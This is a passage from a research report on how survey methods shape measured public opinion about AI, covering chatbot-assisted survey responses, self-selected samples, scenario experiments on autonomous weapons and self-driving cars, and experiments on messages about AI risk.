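| Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* | Prolific submissions in which ChatGPT supplied part of an answer | 1% of 712,930 |

The problem varies enormously by platform in all of the results. Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, is by far the worst, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. With about 200 people in each group, Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference between their figures for Prolific and for people who took part in person.

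Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence on how often survey workers use chatbots, because 408 weekly ChatGPT users gave them their chat histories and Prolific records. About 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but its help appeared in only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those. This explains how surveys of workers can find that AI use is common even though it affects little of the data. The 1% may be too low, since most of these workers also used other AI services that the researchers could not see. But if it is right, chatbot help can change a percentage in a Prolific survey by at most about one point.

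The figure may not stay low, because workers have incentives to cheat. Workers had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions in 60 submissions for which payment had been decided, and researchers approved all 60. Half of the assisted submissions involved multiple-choice or similar answers, which Prolific's detector for chatbot help does not check. Cost is the main deterrent to full automation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an expert who knew the tests built a program that evaded every one it tried, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Somebody who wants to change a poll's result, rather than collect the payment, might be willing to pay that.

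### Simulated respondents

Some researchers use AI respondents deliberately. In "silicon sampling", as *Simulating Public Opinion* describes it, they give a language model a demographic profile and ask it to answer as someone with that profile would. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) explores a compromise that combines people and AI. It found that Prolific respondents were more willing to take part when the data were not sensitive, the AI had little autonomy and the pay was high.

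In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents representing simulated Americans draft rules for large groups of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible round because the simulated people were so easy to satisfy. Real Americans disagree more. In the Rutgers University poll, they were split between strict and minimal regulation. Anthis and colleagues say that they did not intend the simulated people to forecast human behaviour accurately, and that the method should amplify human input instead of replacing it.

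Automated and simulated answers are a bigger problem in surveys about AI than in surveys about topics like parking. Companies train their models to take or avoid certain positions, and this training can still affect a model's answers when it is told to play a character. Westwood's program never endorsed two statements on a scale measuring people's appetite for chaos, whatever persona it was given. A model's answers about whether AI companies can be trusted might be just as constrained, and the survey would count them as public opinion.

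People who use AI to answer surveys also probably like AI more than others do. Zhang and colleagues asked their respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed, the averages were 1.22 and 0.85, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the original gap may have reflected sincere opinions, since some of those who failed probably use AI this way and see nothing wrong with it. Excluding them would remove real supporters of AI from the sample.

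Even honest opt-in respondents may be unusually familiar with AI. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, and about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. Weighting by age and education won't correct for this if weekly users hold different opinions from other people of the same age and education.

### An audience that chose the subject

The Harvard event survey of March 2026 is an extreme case of self-selection. The audience had come to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Of about 180 people there, 129 answered a survey beforehand and 113 answered one afterwards. Soares and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, who chaired the event, could match the before and after answers of 89 people. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and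 After a Public Event*, reports that the median respondent after the event put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 60–80% if AI development continued largely unimpeded. It gives the median as 70%, the middle of that range.

The talk accounts for only a small part of that figure. The audience's average estimate was 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it, a rise of about 6 points. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2% in the earlier survey that supplied the question, so the audience was already about 34 points above them before Soares spoke. The answer ranges and the later date explain some of that gap, but much of the rest is probably due to who chose to come.

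The event survey also included the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which other surveys had put to very different samples.

| Sample | Date | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 89 people at the Harvard event, before the talk | March 2026 | 93% |
| 1,001 American voters polled by YouGov | July 2023 | 70% |
| American adults recruited on Prolific by Rethink Priorities | 2023 | 59% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |

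Two groups connected with one university differ by more than 50 points, although only four of the 89 attendees were undergraduates. None of the four samples was random, so none can be relied on to represent the whole country. The 11-point gap between YouGov and Rethink Priorities is closer to the differences that usually puzzle readers of AI polls, and both used opt-in sources in the same year.

### Voters, adults and other countries

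A poll's sample can also represent one population well and another badly. In Chooi's analysis, the estimate of support for Kamala Harris had almost no bias when the sample included all adults, but was too high when it included only likely voters. Polls of registered voters, such as Fox News's, leave out unregistered people, who tend to be younger.

Whether a poll samples registered voters or all adults probably makes little difference on most AI questions. Suppose a quarter of adults are unregistered and they are 10 points less worried than registered voters. A poll of all adults would then show 2.5 points less worry than a poll of registered voters. The actual difference may be even smaller, because probability panels contain too many voters. In early 2026, Fox News's registered voters and Pew's adults gave almost the same answer on whether AI is moving too fast.

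Country matters much more, as Gallup's 37-country survey showed, yet most reports on public attitudes to AI cover only a few rich countries. Dreksler and colleagues based their review mainly on North America and Europe, and describe the Global South as starkly underrepresented in AI surveys. They note that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain.

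Translating American questions would not be enough to fill the gap. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI. Only six had an author from the Global South, and 11 had no author from the country they studied. Fourteen claimed representative samples, but they used the word inconsistently. Errors can also go unnoticed in small groups within a well-surveyed country. The review cites British health surveys in which one agency found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%, while the agencies' figures for the white majority showed no such discrepancy.

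### What opt-in samples can still show

Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, defends opt-in polls. He points out that they were more accurate than random-sample polls in the 2020 presidential election, and that YouGov, whose Holocaust result did not hold up, is one of the better opt-in firms. He argues that quality depends on the topic and the subgroup. Two AAPOR task forces were less favourable. *The Accuracy of Measurements* quotes one from 2010, which found opt-in samples generally less accurate, and one from 2013, which said they had often done well in elections but that the evidence was less clear outside elections, as with polls about AI.

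Opt-in panels are easier to defend for experiments than for estimating how many people are worried. Suppose a panel overstates worry about AI by 5 points, so that 55% of the control group is worried instead of 50%. If a message raises worry by 6 points, the group that sees it will be at 61% instead of 56%, and the estimated effect is still 6 points. Researchers who have run the same experiments on opt-in and national samples have often found similar effects. But the bias cancels only if the message works about equally well on the people the panel over-represents and on everyone else. Careless respondents also reduce the estimated effect, so if 10% of a sample ignores the message, an effect of 6 points shrinks to 5.4.

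Nobody appears to have published a test that asked a probability panel and an opt-in panel the same AI question at the same time. The closest comparison is on whether AI is developing too fast. The share who thought so was 7 or 8 points higher in YouGov's opt-in panel than in the probability panels of Pew and AP-NORC. Pew polled before YouGov and AP-NORC polled after it, yet Pew and AP-NORC got similar results, so a change in opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap is a little larger than the average error Pew measured for opt-in samples, though differences in the answer options may have contributed.

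Some larger disagreements occurred between surveys that all recruit at random, so opt-in sampling can't explain them. Quinnipiac's results differed from Gallup's on whether AI does more harm than good, and from Annenberg's on whether the government does enough to regulate it. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, while the other two survey panel members online, and nobody has tested how much that changes answers about AI.

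## How scenario details change judgements of autonomous AI

Polls often ask about AI autonomy in general terms, such as whether people worry that AI models will act on their own. Scenario experiments ask people to judge a particular case, which gives researchers more control over what respondents have in mind. But small details of the case can change answers as much as autonomy does, and researchers may change those details without noticing. The best evidence comes from research on autonomous weapons, because political scientists have studied them for more than a decade and publicly debated what the results mean.

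### Conjoint experiments

A conjoint experiment is a vignette experiment that varies several features at once, typically by showing respondents two profiles side by side and asking which they prefer. A computer sets each feature at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each one affects the choice, because the others balance out over many comparisons.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* used this design with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a balanced summary of the benefits and risks of each use. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally.

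The main result of such an experiment is the marginal mean, which is how often people chose a profile with a given feature, averaged over all the other features. One profile in each pair has to win, so the average is 50%. Proposals that favoured safety beat those that favoured innovation by 12 points, or about 56% to 44%. These are shares of choices, so they don't show that 56% of people put safety first. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People chose the safety proposals more often in all seven countries, although the gap in China could be due to chance. When people rated the proposals one at a time, even the less popular kinds scored above the middle of the scale.

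A conjoint experiment controls only the features it lists. None of these proposals stated its downsides, for example, so some respondents may have assumed that safety rules would delay useful products. Researchers can add features. An experiment on officers at two American war colleges, described in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, varied nine attributes of military AI. But longer profiles take more effort to read, and some random combinations of features will make no sense.

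### Information equivalence

When one detail of a story changes, people often revise their picture of the rest. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a scenario information equivalent if they leave respondents with the same beliefs about everything except the detail under study. If Z is the version a person reads and B stands for that person's beliefs about the background, the condition is:

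B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0), for every respondent

Random assignment does not guarantee this. It makes the groups of people alike, but not the situations they imagine.

In 2015, Dafoe and colleagues showed 3,080 Americans a story about a country developing nuclear weapons and asked whether they would support attacking it. Half read that the country was a democracy and half that it was not. The researchers then asked about ten background features, such as the country's region, wealth, religion and trade. These questions were placebo tests, meaning that the two groups should give similar answers if the wording changes only their beliefs about whether the country is a democracy. In the simplest version of the story, the groups gave different answers on all ten. People told that the country was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States, as real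 democracies often are.

The same problem can arise with the AI agent that orders medicines for a hospital. Suppose half of respondents read that a pharmacist approves each order, and half read that the agent acts without human approval. The second wording may also suggest that the hospital is reckless, or that there is an emergency and no time to ask. Say that removing approval, with everything else fixed, lowers acceptance by 10 points. People who think the hospital reckless are 40 points less accepting, and people who imagine an emergency are 30 points more accepting. If the wording makes an extra 30% of respondents suspect recklessness and an extra 20% imagine an emergency, and the influences simply add up, then:

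measured effect = −10 − (0.30 × 40) + (0.20 × 30) = −16 points

A second team sets its story in a crowded emergency department at 3 a.m. Here the same words make only an extra 5% suspect recklessness, while an extra 60% imagine a crisis:

measured effect = −10 − (0.05 × 40) + (0.60 × 30) = +6 points

One team would report that the public dislikes autonomous agents and the other would report that the public welcomes them, even though people in both samples place the same value on human approval.

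Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling people to treat the story as general and not about a real country made little difference. Specifying the country's military strength, trade and alliances narrowed the gaps in beliefs about those subjects but left large ones on region, wealth and religion. The most effective remedy was a story in which luck decided whether the country was a democracy. An officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president died and the military took over, or the president survived and the country remained a democracy. Respondents had less reason to infer anything else about the country from whether the president survived.

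In the hospital example, the story could say that managers drew lots to decide which wards need a pharmacist's approval, but even that may not be enough. In another test, a company gave out childcare places by lottery, and winners and losers still formed somewhat different beliefs about the company, perhaps because winners assumed there were more places.

These inferences do not always change the conclusion. In the nuclear weapons experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy in every version. But researchers can't know whether the inferences matter without checking, and Dafoe and colleagues found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of the scenario experiments they reviewed.

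### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Surveys about them matter legally because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners for a ban argue that public opposition shows these weapons violate the clause.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about fully autonomous weapons through YouGov and published the results on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). She found that 55% opposed the weapons, 26% favoured them and 18% were not sure. Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers, and many of those who were not sure leaned towards caution.

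*Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes experiments that compared a bare question like Carpenter's with versions that supplied a military context. Some respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops, some that they were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were no more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary and when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

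Carpenter replied in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that the added contexts gave people only reasons to approve. No group read about weapons malfunctioning or killing civilians, although respondents in her own survey had raised such fears unprompted. She thought the question without added context was the best guide to public conscience, and noted that 48% of Horowitz's own sample were opposed when asked it, with 38% in favour and 15% unsure.

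Horowitz accepted that unfavourable contexts would probably increase opposition to the weapons and were worth testing. But he argued that asking the question without context is not neutral either, because people who dislike all weapons will oppose autonomous ones whatever they think of autonomy. The two researchers were largely measuring different things, since Carpenter wanted to know what people think without being influenced, and Horowitz wanted to know how far political argument could change their views.

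Other polls have worded the bare question differently. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a survey that contrasted these weapons with today's drones, whose targets humans select. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) covers a Gallup poll about AI-enabled weapons, a broader category that could include weapons under human control.

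| Survey of Americans | What respondents judged | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, in Duck of Minerva | Machines making lethal targeting decisions | 55% | 26% |
| Horowitz's group without context, in Duck of Minerva | Autonomous weapons | 48% | 38% |
| Ipsos | Using weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention | 52% | 24% |
| Gallup, in Axios | Developing AI-enabled weapons | 48% | 39% |

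Opposition to autonomous weapons stayed between 48% and 55% over 12 years, while support ranged from 24% to 39%. Answers vary more by country than with these changes in wording. In the Ipsos survey, 50% of Indian respondents supported the weapons and 37% opposed them.

### Assumptions about error

A June 2022 experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, separated attitudes to autonomy from dislike of weapons in general. In the scenario given to 999 Americans, the commander of a United Nations operation against insurgents in Nigeria planned to strike a suspected training camp. Respondents said whether they preferred that the commander use a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Both drones fired a missile, so opposition to missiles could not affect the choice. When the scenario did not mention how often each drone hit the wrong people, only 7% preferred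 the autonomous one.

People expected a drone described as "autonomous" to be less accurate. When the researchers showed the same story to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, the average estimate was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. The low support in the original experiment therefore reflected some mixture of objections to autonomy and a belief that the autonomous drone would kill more civilians.

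Other groups in the main experiment read that the two drones were equally risky, or that the autonomous one was less risky. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports the effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who chose the remote-controlled one. Equal risk doubled the odds, which implies that support rose from 7% to about 13%. Making the remote-controlled drone slightly riskier multiplied the odds by another ten, which implies roughly 60% support. Making it riskier still raised support only a little more.

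People's assumption that the machine is inaccurate can't explain most of their aversion, because correcting it won over only about 6 people in 100. A slight advantage in accuracy won over nearly half of the sample. Many people apparently prefer human control when all else is equal but will give it up to save civilians. Surveys will therefore find near-unanimous opposition to autonomy when the scenario makes the two options equally accurate, and majority support when it makes the machine slightly more accurate.

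The same researchers and a fourth colleague ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, because earlier experiments had often used terrorists, which might have inflated approval. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries and that the type of enemy had no significant effect. Details that look important may therefore not change people's judgements, and researchers need experiments to find out which ones do.

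Some people's opposition does not depend on outcomes. *Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) used two national surveys to distinguish people's reasons. It found that moral conviction was common, but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

### Rivals with the same weapons

People also become more supportive of autonomous weapons when they think another country is building them. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 internet users by Brookings, an American think tank, overall support for AI in warfare was higher if adversaries were developing it, with 51% of men and 39% of women in favour under that condition. Gallup's 2025 poll found a similar shift.

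Mentioning a rival could change several beliefs at once, by suggesting that the weapons work, that war is closer, or that a ban has no chance. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a 2025 study of 2,500 Americans, telling people that rivals or allies were already developing such weapons raised support for developing them but did not change support for global cooperation to limit military AI. This suggests that the news did not convince people that limits were hopeless, since support for cooperation should then have fallen.

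### Tasks that change along with autonomy

The largest recent survey of military AI shows how easily other details of a scenario can change along with the level of autonomy. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six uses, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country rated the last use lowest, but its average fell below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale only in Britain, at 3.89.

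This result seems much milder than the 61% opposition that Ipsos found across 26 countries. But the item described a "defense system" attacking enemy units on a battlefield, which implies a justified purpose and no civilians nearby. Jungherr and colleagues expect that describing an offensive weapon would have provoked stronger objections of principle.

The survey's six items also differ in more than lethality and autonomy. In the lethal use that keeps a human in charge, AI suggests options for an attack, while in the fully autonomous one it destroys units. Some of the drop in respondents' approval between the two may come from this change of task. To isolate the effect of requiring human approval, the survey would have needed to describe the same task with and without it.

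The survey does show that people's objections to "killer robots" are a poor guide to their views on other military uses of AI. People who believed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were hardly less supportive of the six uses overall. The standardised coefficient, which is the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the belief, was −0.02. It was −0.17 for the fully autonomous use alone. The belief that AI benefits society predicted overall support much more strongly, with a coefficient of 0.63.

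### The Moral Machine and equal treatment

The best-known scenario experiment on machine autonomy is the Moral Machine, a website built by Edmond Awad, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues. It showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked which of two groups the car should spare. The groups varied in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and other features, which made the site a conjoint experiment. In a 2018 paper, the team analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

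Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that the Moral Machine website forced people to discriminate. When they let respondents say that a car should treat the two sides equally, most chose that option for traits such as sex and social status.

A forced choice can make a minority's preference look like the public's. Suppose 80% of people want a car to ignore social status, 15% want it to spare the higher-status person and 5% the lower-status one. If the first group has to choose and does so at random, the result is 55% to 45% in favour of sparing the higher-status person. With millions of decisions the margin of error is tiny, so the result looks conclusive even though 80% of people want the car to ignore status.

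The Moral Machine team published a reply defending its method. The case for a forced choice is that a car which can't avoid a crash must still hit somebody, and "treat them equally" does not say whom. Equal treatment is also an easy principle to endorse in the abstract. These points justify using forced choices to rank considerations, such as whether numbers matter more than age, but they don't show that people want a car to use every consideration on the list. Bigman and Gray's version is a better guide to that. Quinnipiac's choice between human misuse and autonomous agents had the same limit, because it showed which danger people fear more but not how many fear each. So did the drone experiment, where nobody could choose to call off the strike.

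### Abstract and detailed scenarios

Researchers disagree about how much detail a scenario should contain. Short, abstract scenarios are easier to read and seem to apply more widely, but they leave respondents to fill in the gaps themselves. Ryan Brutger, Joshua Kertzer and colleagues tested this in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* by running political science experiments at different levels of detail. Presenting a situation as openly hypothetical made little difference. Adding background detail made the measured effects smaller, and naming real actors changed results only in some cases.

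When an effect is smaller in a longer scenario, people may have overlooked the crucial sentence, or the extra facts may have ruled out mistaken inferences. Either way, studies with abstract and detailed scenarios can report effects of different sizes even when the underlying attitudes are the same.

Abstract scenarios may also be less general than they look. In Dafoe and colleagues' experiment, respondents thought all the versions were more typical of the Middle East and North Africa than of Western Europe. But each added detail makes a scenario less likely to resemble anything real, and detail can also widen the differences in what respondents assume about each version. For example, specifying that a country is in the Middle East would strengthen the link people see between democracy and religion, so their beliefs about religion would differ more between the versions.

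The sensible compromise is to write a short scenario that specifies the few facts most likely to affect judgements of autonomy, vary one of them, and check what people inferred about the rest. One story still can't represent all autonomous AI, so some researchers use stimulus sampling, which means testing many stories of the same kind.

### What every autonomy scenario should state

The experiments on weapons and cars, and the logic of information equivalence, suggest that researchers should fix five features of a scenario, except any they are deliberately varying.

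| Feature | What to state | What people may assume otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the AI does, and to whom | Anything from sending an email to firing a missile |
| Stakes | What a mistake would cost, and how likely it is | That the machine makes more mistakes than a person |
| Human oversight | Who can approve, monitor or stop the AI | That the operator is reckless, or that there is no time to ask |
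| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the action, and how soon | That mistakes are permanent |
| Human alternative | Who would do the job instead, and how well | A perfect expert, or nobody at all |

When a survey question doesn't state the stakes, it can produce a large majority that is hard to interpret. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults in 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, and 85% agreed that developers should start adding safeguards against the risks of AI systems that can feel and perceive. The researchers note that the question did not specify the risks or who would face them. Some respondents may have been thinking of harm to people and others of harm to the AI.

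Survey scenarios need to describe human oversight more precisely than "with a human involved". In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not raise support for the autonomous drone. Yet in a separate survey of 1,037 Americans by the same researchers, 57% thought it harder to hold somebody legally accountable for deaths caused by such a drone. Respondents evidently did not see the ability to punish someone afterwards as a substitute for having a person who can stop the strike.

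Reversibility is the least studied of the five scenario details. Destroying a target is permanent, so experiments on weapons can't show how people would judge software agents whose actions someone can cancel. There is little evidence on civilian agents in general.

In a hospital scenario that fixed all five features, an AI agent might reorder a ward's antibiotics every evening. A wrong order would delay treatment by a day, staff could cancel any order until morning, and pharmacists would otherwise place the orders and make mistakes equally often. Half of the respondents would read that a pharmacist approves each order, and half that nobody does. Both groups would read that the hospital drew lots to decide which wards require approval. Afterwards, everyone would say how careful they thought the hospital was, how often the agent made mistakes and whether there was an emergency. If the two groups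 gave similar answers to those questions, the difference in acceptance would be a reasonable measure of how much people value human approval in that setting.

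## Why experiments on AI risk messages disagree

Message experiments vary what people read before answering survey questions, to find out whether arguments about AI risk change their minds. Their results seem to conflict. In some, reading a few headlines about catastrophe made people more worried. In another, extinction was the weakest of the themes tested, and in one small survey, people who read arguments that AI is dangerous ended up thinking it was less dangerous. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much people read, what the researchers compared it with and what they measured afterwards.

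### Headlines, articles and slogans about extinction

Critics of extinction warnings often complain that they distract the public from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people from Prolific in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone.

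The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1 to 5 scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, but did not consistently lower ratings of present harms. Every group rated present harms as likelier than catastrophe. The University of Zurich's summary, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, presents this as greater worry about present risks, but the experiments measured capability, likelihood and impact rather than worry. People rated the two kinds of risk about equally on impact.

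A master's student at Oxford compared tones instead of subjects, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read a fearful article about the risks of advanced AI, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce them, a mixture of both, or no article. On a scale of existential risk from 1 to 7, 9% chose 7 after the fearful article, compared with 2% of those who read no article. The fearful article also raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. All three articles raised support for a regulator like the FDA, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Because there was only one article for each tone, the student could not separate the effect of tone from the effects of other differences between the articles. For instance, readers found the fearful article less credible, which reduced its effect.

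For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times over, and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is an ineffective theme with the general public, perhaps because people avoid thinking about death and have no personal experience of the danger.

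Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling, a forced-choice method that only ranks the messages. Suppose a message about jobs would make 8 people in 100 more willing to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would do the same for 5. The extinction message would lose nearly every comparison even though it works. If none of the 18 messages changed anybody's mind, one of them would still come first. The study had no control group and did not measure opinions before and after, so its ranking is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines make catastrophe seem more possible. In both studies, people found present harms more pressing.

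The ranking also depends on only a few messages per theme. One of the three mental health messages, about an AI therapist, lowered that theme's ranking. People picked the other two as best about as often as they picked them as worst. With three different extinction messages, that theme might also have ranked higher or lower.

Critics of phrases such as "the model thinks" argue that human-like language gives readers exaggerated ideas of what AI can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had Prolific users read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, with the same content written in either human-like or neutral language. The two versions had much the same effect on views about jobs, safety testing, loss of control and society.

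A further 97 people read what Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet, excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's impact on society and less confident in safety testing. The result on society is more reliable because Hou and colleagues asked the same question before and after. For safety testing and loss of control, they asked different questions each time, in the same order for everyone, so a difference between the questions could look like a change of mind or hide one. The comparison between the two writing styles avoids this problem because both groups answered the same questions, but the Doomsday readers had no such comparison group.

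### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, describes four informal polls in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The polls covered about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main round, all recruited through the online platform Positly. Respondents estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

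In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments. For example, one argument in AI Impacts' online collection is that AI could give some people the power to create a future that everyone else would consider catastrophic. The listed replies are that human values may be fairly similar, and that the same worry applies to anything that empowers people. After reading, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as lopsided as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 tries.

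AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The counterarguments are probably why estimates fell in the first round and rose in the main one, but AI Impacts compared separate rounds and did not assign the counterarguments at random. The rise is also less certain than the earlier fall, because about 100 people went up and 75 went down, a gap that chance would produce about 6 times in 100.

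The answer format mattered as well. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. The people with buttons gave lower estimates before reading anything, which AI Impacts attributes to the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" making small answers seem acceptable. People with sliders changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice, so some of the changes that looked like persuasion were probably response error.

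One of the eleven arguments AI Impacts tested was a decoy. AI Impacts presented it as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only about how AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third highest for how compelling people found it and third lowest for raising their estimates of the risk. AI Impacts took this as evidence against the idea that the public can tell a real argument from noise. In the comments on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, one reader replied that the decoy is a good argument that AI will contribute to music production, so people may have rated it for that. The ranking is also imprecise. With 500 people spread over eleven arguments, each argument had about 45 readers, of whom about 16 would have changed their estimates. If two or three people had responded differently, the decoy could have moved several places.

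The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least. The argument was that experts put "substantial credence" on human extinction, with 5% given as an example. Respondents' average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%, so although the message was meant as a warning, it gave most people who took the experts seriously a good reason to lower their answer.

AI Impacts' figures also show why researchers should measure change rather than ask people to report it. In a pilot by Wilson, an advocate of a mass movement for AI safety, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% said it had increased their concern. In AI Impacts' main round, only 20% raised their estimates. The studies used different materials and outcomes, but asking people whether a text has made them more concerned also invites acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a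 question suggests. People who give two separate estimates register a change only by giving a different number.

### Treatment strength

Treatment strength is how much a message changes what people know or think about, compared with the control group. It depends on the message's length and content, how much attention people pay, and what the control group reads, but researchers often treat it as the same for everyone.

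In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested messages only one or two sentences long. They surveyed 1,936 members of NORC's probability panel in March 2020 and gave everyone a definition of AI. One group also read a sentence about AI improving lives, another read one saying that it could spell the end of humanity, a third read both, and a control group read neither. Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one, 2.55 after both and 2.50 in the control group. Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant, at 0.17 standard deviations. Bingaman and colleagues suggested that such brief messages were too weak to show more. The control group was also not quite neutral, because the definition mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves".

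An experiment can also be weak because the control group reads nearly as much as the treatment group. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a test with 403 people for the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025. Half read one-sentence definitions of 16 concerns about AI, from job losses to superintelligence. The other half also read a longer description of each, with examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant, and the report concludes that extra information made no difference. But both groups had read what the dangers were. With about 200 people in each group, a difference also has to reach roughly 0.2 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so a test of this size would probably have missed Bingaman and colleagues' effect too.

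| Experiment | What people read | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues, 2020; 1,936 people | One sentence, hopeful or frightening | Definition of AI only | Neither sentence differed clearly from the control; 0.17 standard deviations between the two |
| Oxford student; 1,200 people | One article | No article | Highest risk rating chosen by 9% after the fearful article, 2% in the control group |
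| Hoes and Gilardi, 2024; 10,800 people | Five headlines with introductions | No headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe up 0.25 to 0.28 on a 1–5 scale |
| AI Impacts, 2024; about 500 people in the main round | One argument | Their own earlier estimates | Probability up about 1.3 points |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025; 1,063 people | 18 short messages | The other messages | Existential risk last of six themes |
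| Travis M., 2025; 403 people | Long descriptions of 16 concerns | One-sentence definitions | Concern up 0.14 on a 0–4 scale, not significant |
| Hou and colleagues, 2026; 718 people | Seven or eight pages in human-like language | The same pages in neutral language | Little or no difference |
| Hou and colleagues, 2026; 97 people | Excerpts about catastrophic risks | Their own earlier answers | More negative about AI's impact on society |

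The table suggests that messages about danger have a larger effect when people read more of them. Bingaman and colleagues' frightening sentence moved the average by about 2% of the scale's length, while Hoes and Gilardi's headlines moved it by 6% or 7%. Part of that difference may be because Hoes and Gilardi asked about what their headlines described, whereas Bingaman and colleagues asked whether people supported AI, which depends on more than the risk of extinction.

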